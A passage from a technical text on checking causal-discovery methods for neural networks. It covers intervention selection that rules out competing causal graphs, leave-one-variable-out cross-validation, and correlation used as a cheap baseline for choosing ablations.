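Another way to use fewer ablations is to choose those that would distinguish the competing graphs. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with all the candidate models that fit the recorded data. They find an intervention for which two candidates predict different results, run it on the real system, and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until no allowed intervention would distinguish the remaining models. If the true model was among the candidates, all the remaining models correctly predict the result of every allowed intervention, within a set tolerance.

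Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that are given images of three handwritten digits. The size of one digit determines which of the other two matters, and the network must decide whether that digit is at least 5. In the recorded images large digits were red and small ones green, so a network could get the same answers from shape or colour. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new ones. But when the researchers edited one digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's 26 per cent of the time.

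The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image for a set of 15 networks that the candidates could describe. With random interventions and the same stopping rule, the edits departed from the original image by more than eight times as much. The final guarantee held whenever the true model was among the candidates.

Three other networks had a route that bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. The candidates all made the same wrong prediction about this unit, so the procedure had no basis for testing it. With the largest allowed interventions, 97 per cent of runs that could overwrite the unit ended in a false guarantee. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69 per cent of these false guarantees.

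When comparing discovery methods, ablations should therefore cover both pairs on which the methods disagree and random pairs, because an error that all the methods share will appear only in the random sample. By Khanzadeh and colleagues' formula, about 60 random interventions have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an error that affects one intervention in twenty. The complete procedure is not yet practical for language models, because its exact search can take exponential time and the test networks had one known unit for each digit.

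### A check without a reference graph

Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, test a discovery algorithm without any reference graph. They hide the relationship between two variables, X and Y, and check whether the algorithm's graphs can predict it:

1. Run the algorithm on all variables except Y, and again on all variables except X.
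2. Combine the two graphs to decide whether X and Y are directly linked.
3. If they are not, use their parents in the graphs to predict the correlation between X and Y.
4. Compare the prediction with the actual correlation, and repeat for other pairs.

Suppose the graph without Y contains X → Z and the graph without X contains Z → Y. If X also affected Y directly, it would be a hidden common cause of Z and Y in the second graph. That graph shows no hidden common cause, which implies that X affects Y only through Z. If all relationships are linear, with correlations of 0.8 between X and Z and 0.5 between Z and Y, the correlation between X and Y should be their product, 0.4. A measured correlation of 0.7 would count against the algorithm.

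Schkoda and colleagues compare the prediction error with the error of a baseline that uses random sets of variables instead of the parents. In simulations, the rank correlation between the prediction error and the structural Hamming distance was 0.66 for the DirectLiNGAM algorithm and 0.23 for the RCD algorithm. In 23 per cent of the DirectLiNGAM runs, the check could not make a prediction for any pair.

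In a neural network, the check can help reject a graph but not confirm one. It uses only undisturbed activations, and it relies on the faithfulness assumption, which exact copies and cancellations violate. It also requires a separate run of the discovery algorithm for each omitted unit (2,000 runs in the example above), unless the researcher samples the units.

### Why correlation should stay in the comparison

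Plain correlation is a useful baseline even when the estimand is causal. The researcher can compute it from the clean runs they already have. If a more elaborate method cannot rank the ablation effects better than correlation does, there is little reason to use it for that purpose.

Correlation can also serve as a screen if the researcher tests some of the rejected pairs too. In the four-cell design, correlation affects how many pairs the researcher tests from each cell, but it never excludes a pair. Reweighting can then correct for the uneven sampling.

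Other scores that take little compute can direct the work in the same way. The reliability score in *When Attribution Patching Lies* flagged 7 to 19 per cent of components, depending on the model, and correcting the gradient estimates for those components alone reduced the median error by 10 to 30 per cent.

Correlation is most useful for finding the redundant edges that single ablation misses. In the invented example, joint ablation confirmed one in four of the low-effect pairs with a high correlation, but only one in a hundred of those with a low correlation. A researcher who can run only a few joint ablations would do best to start with the highly correlated pairs.
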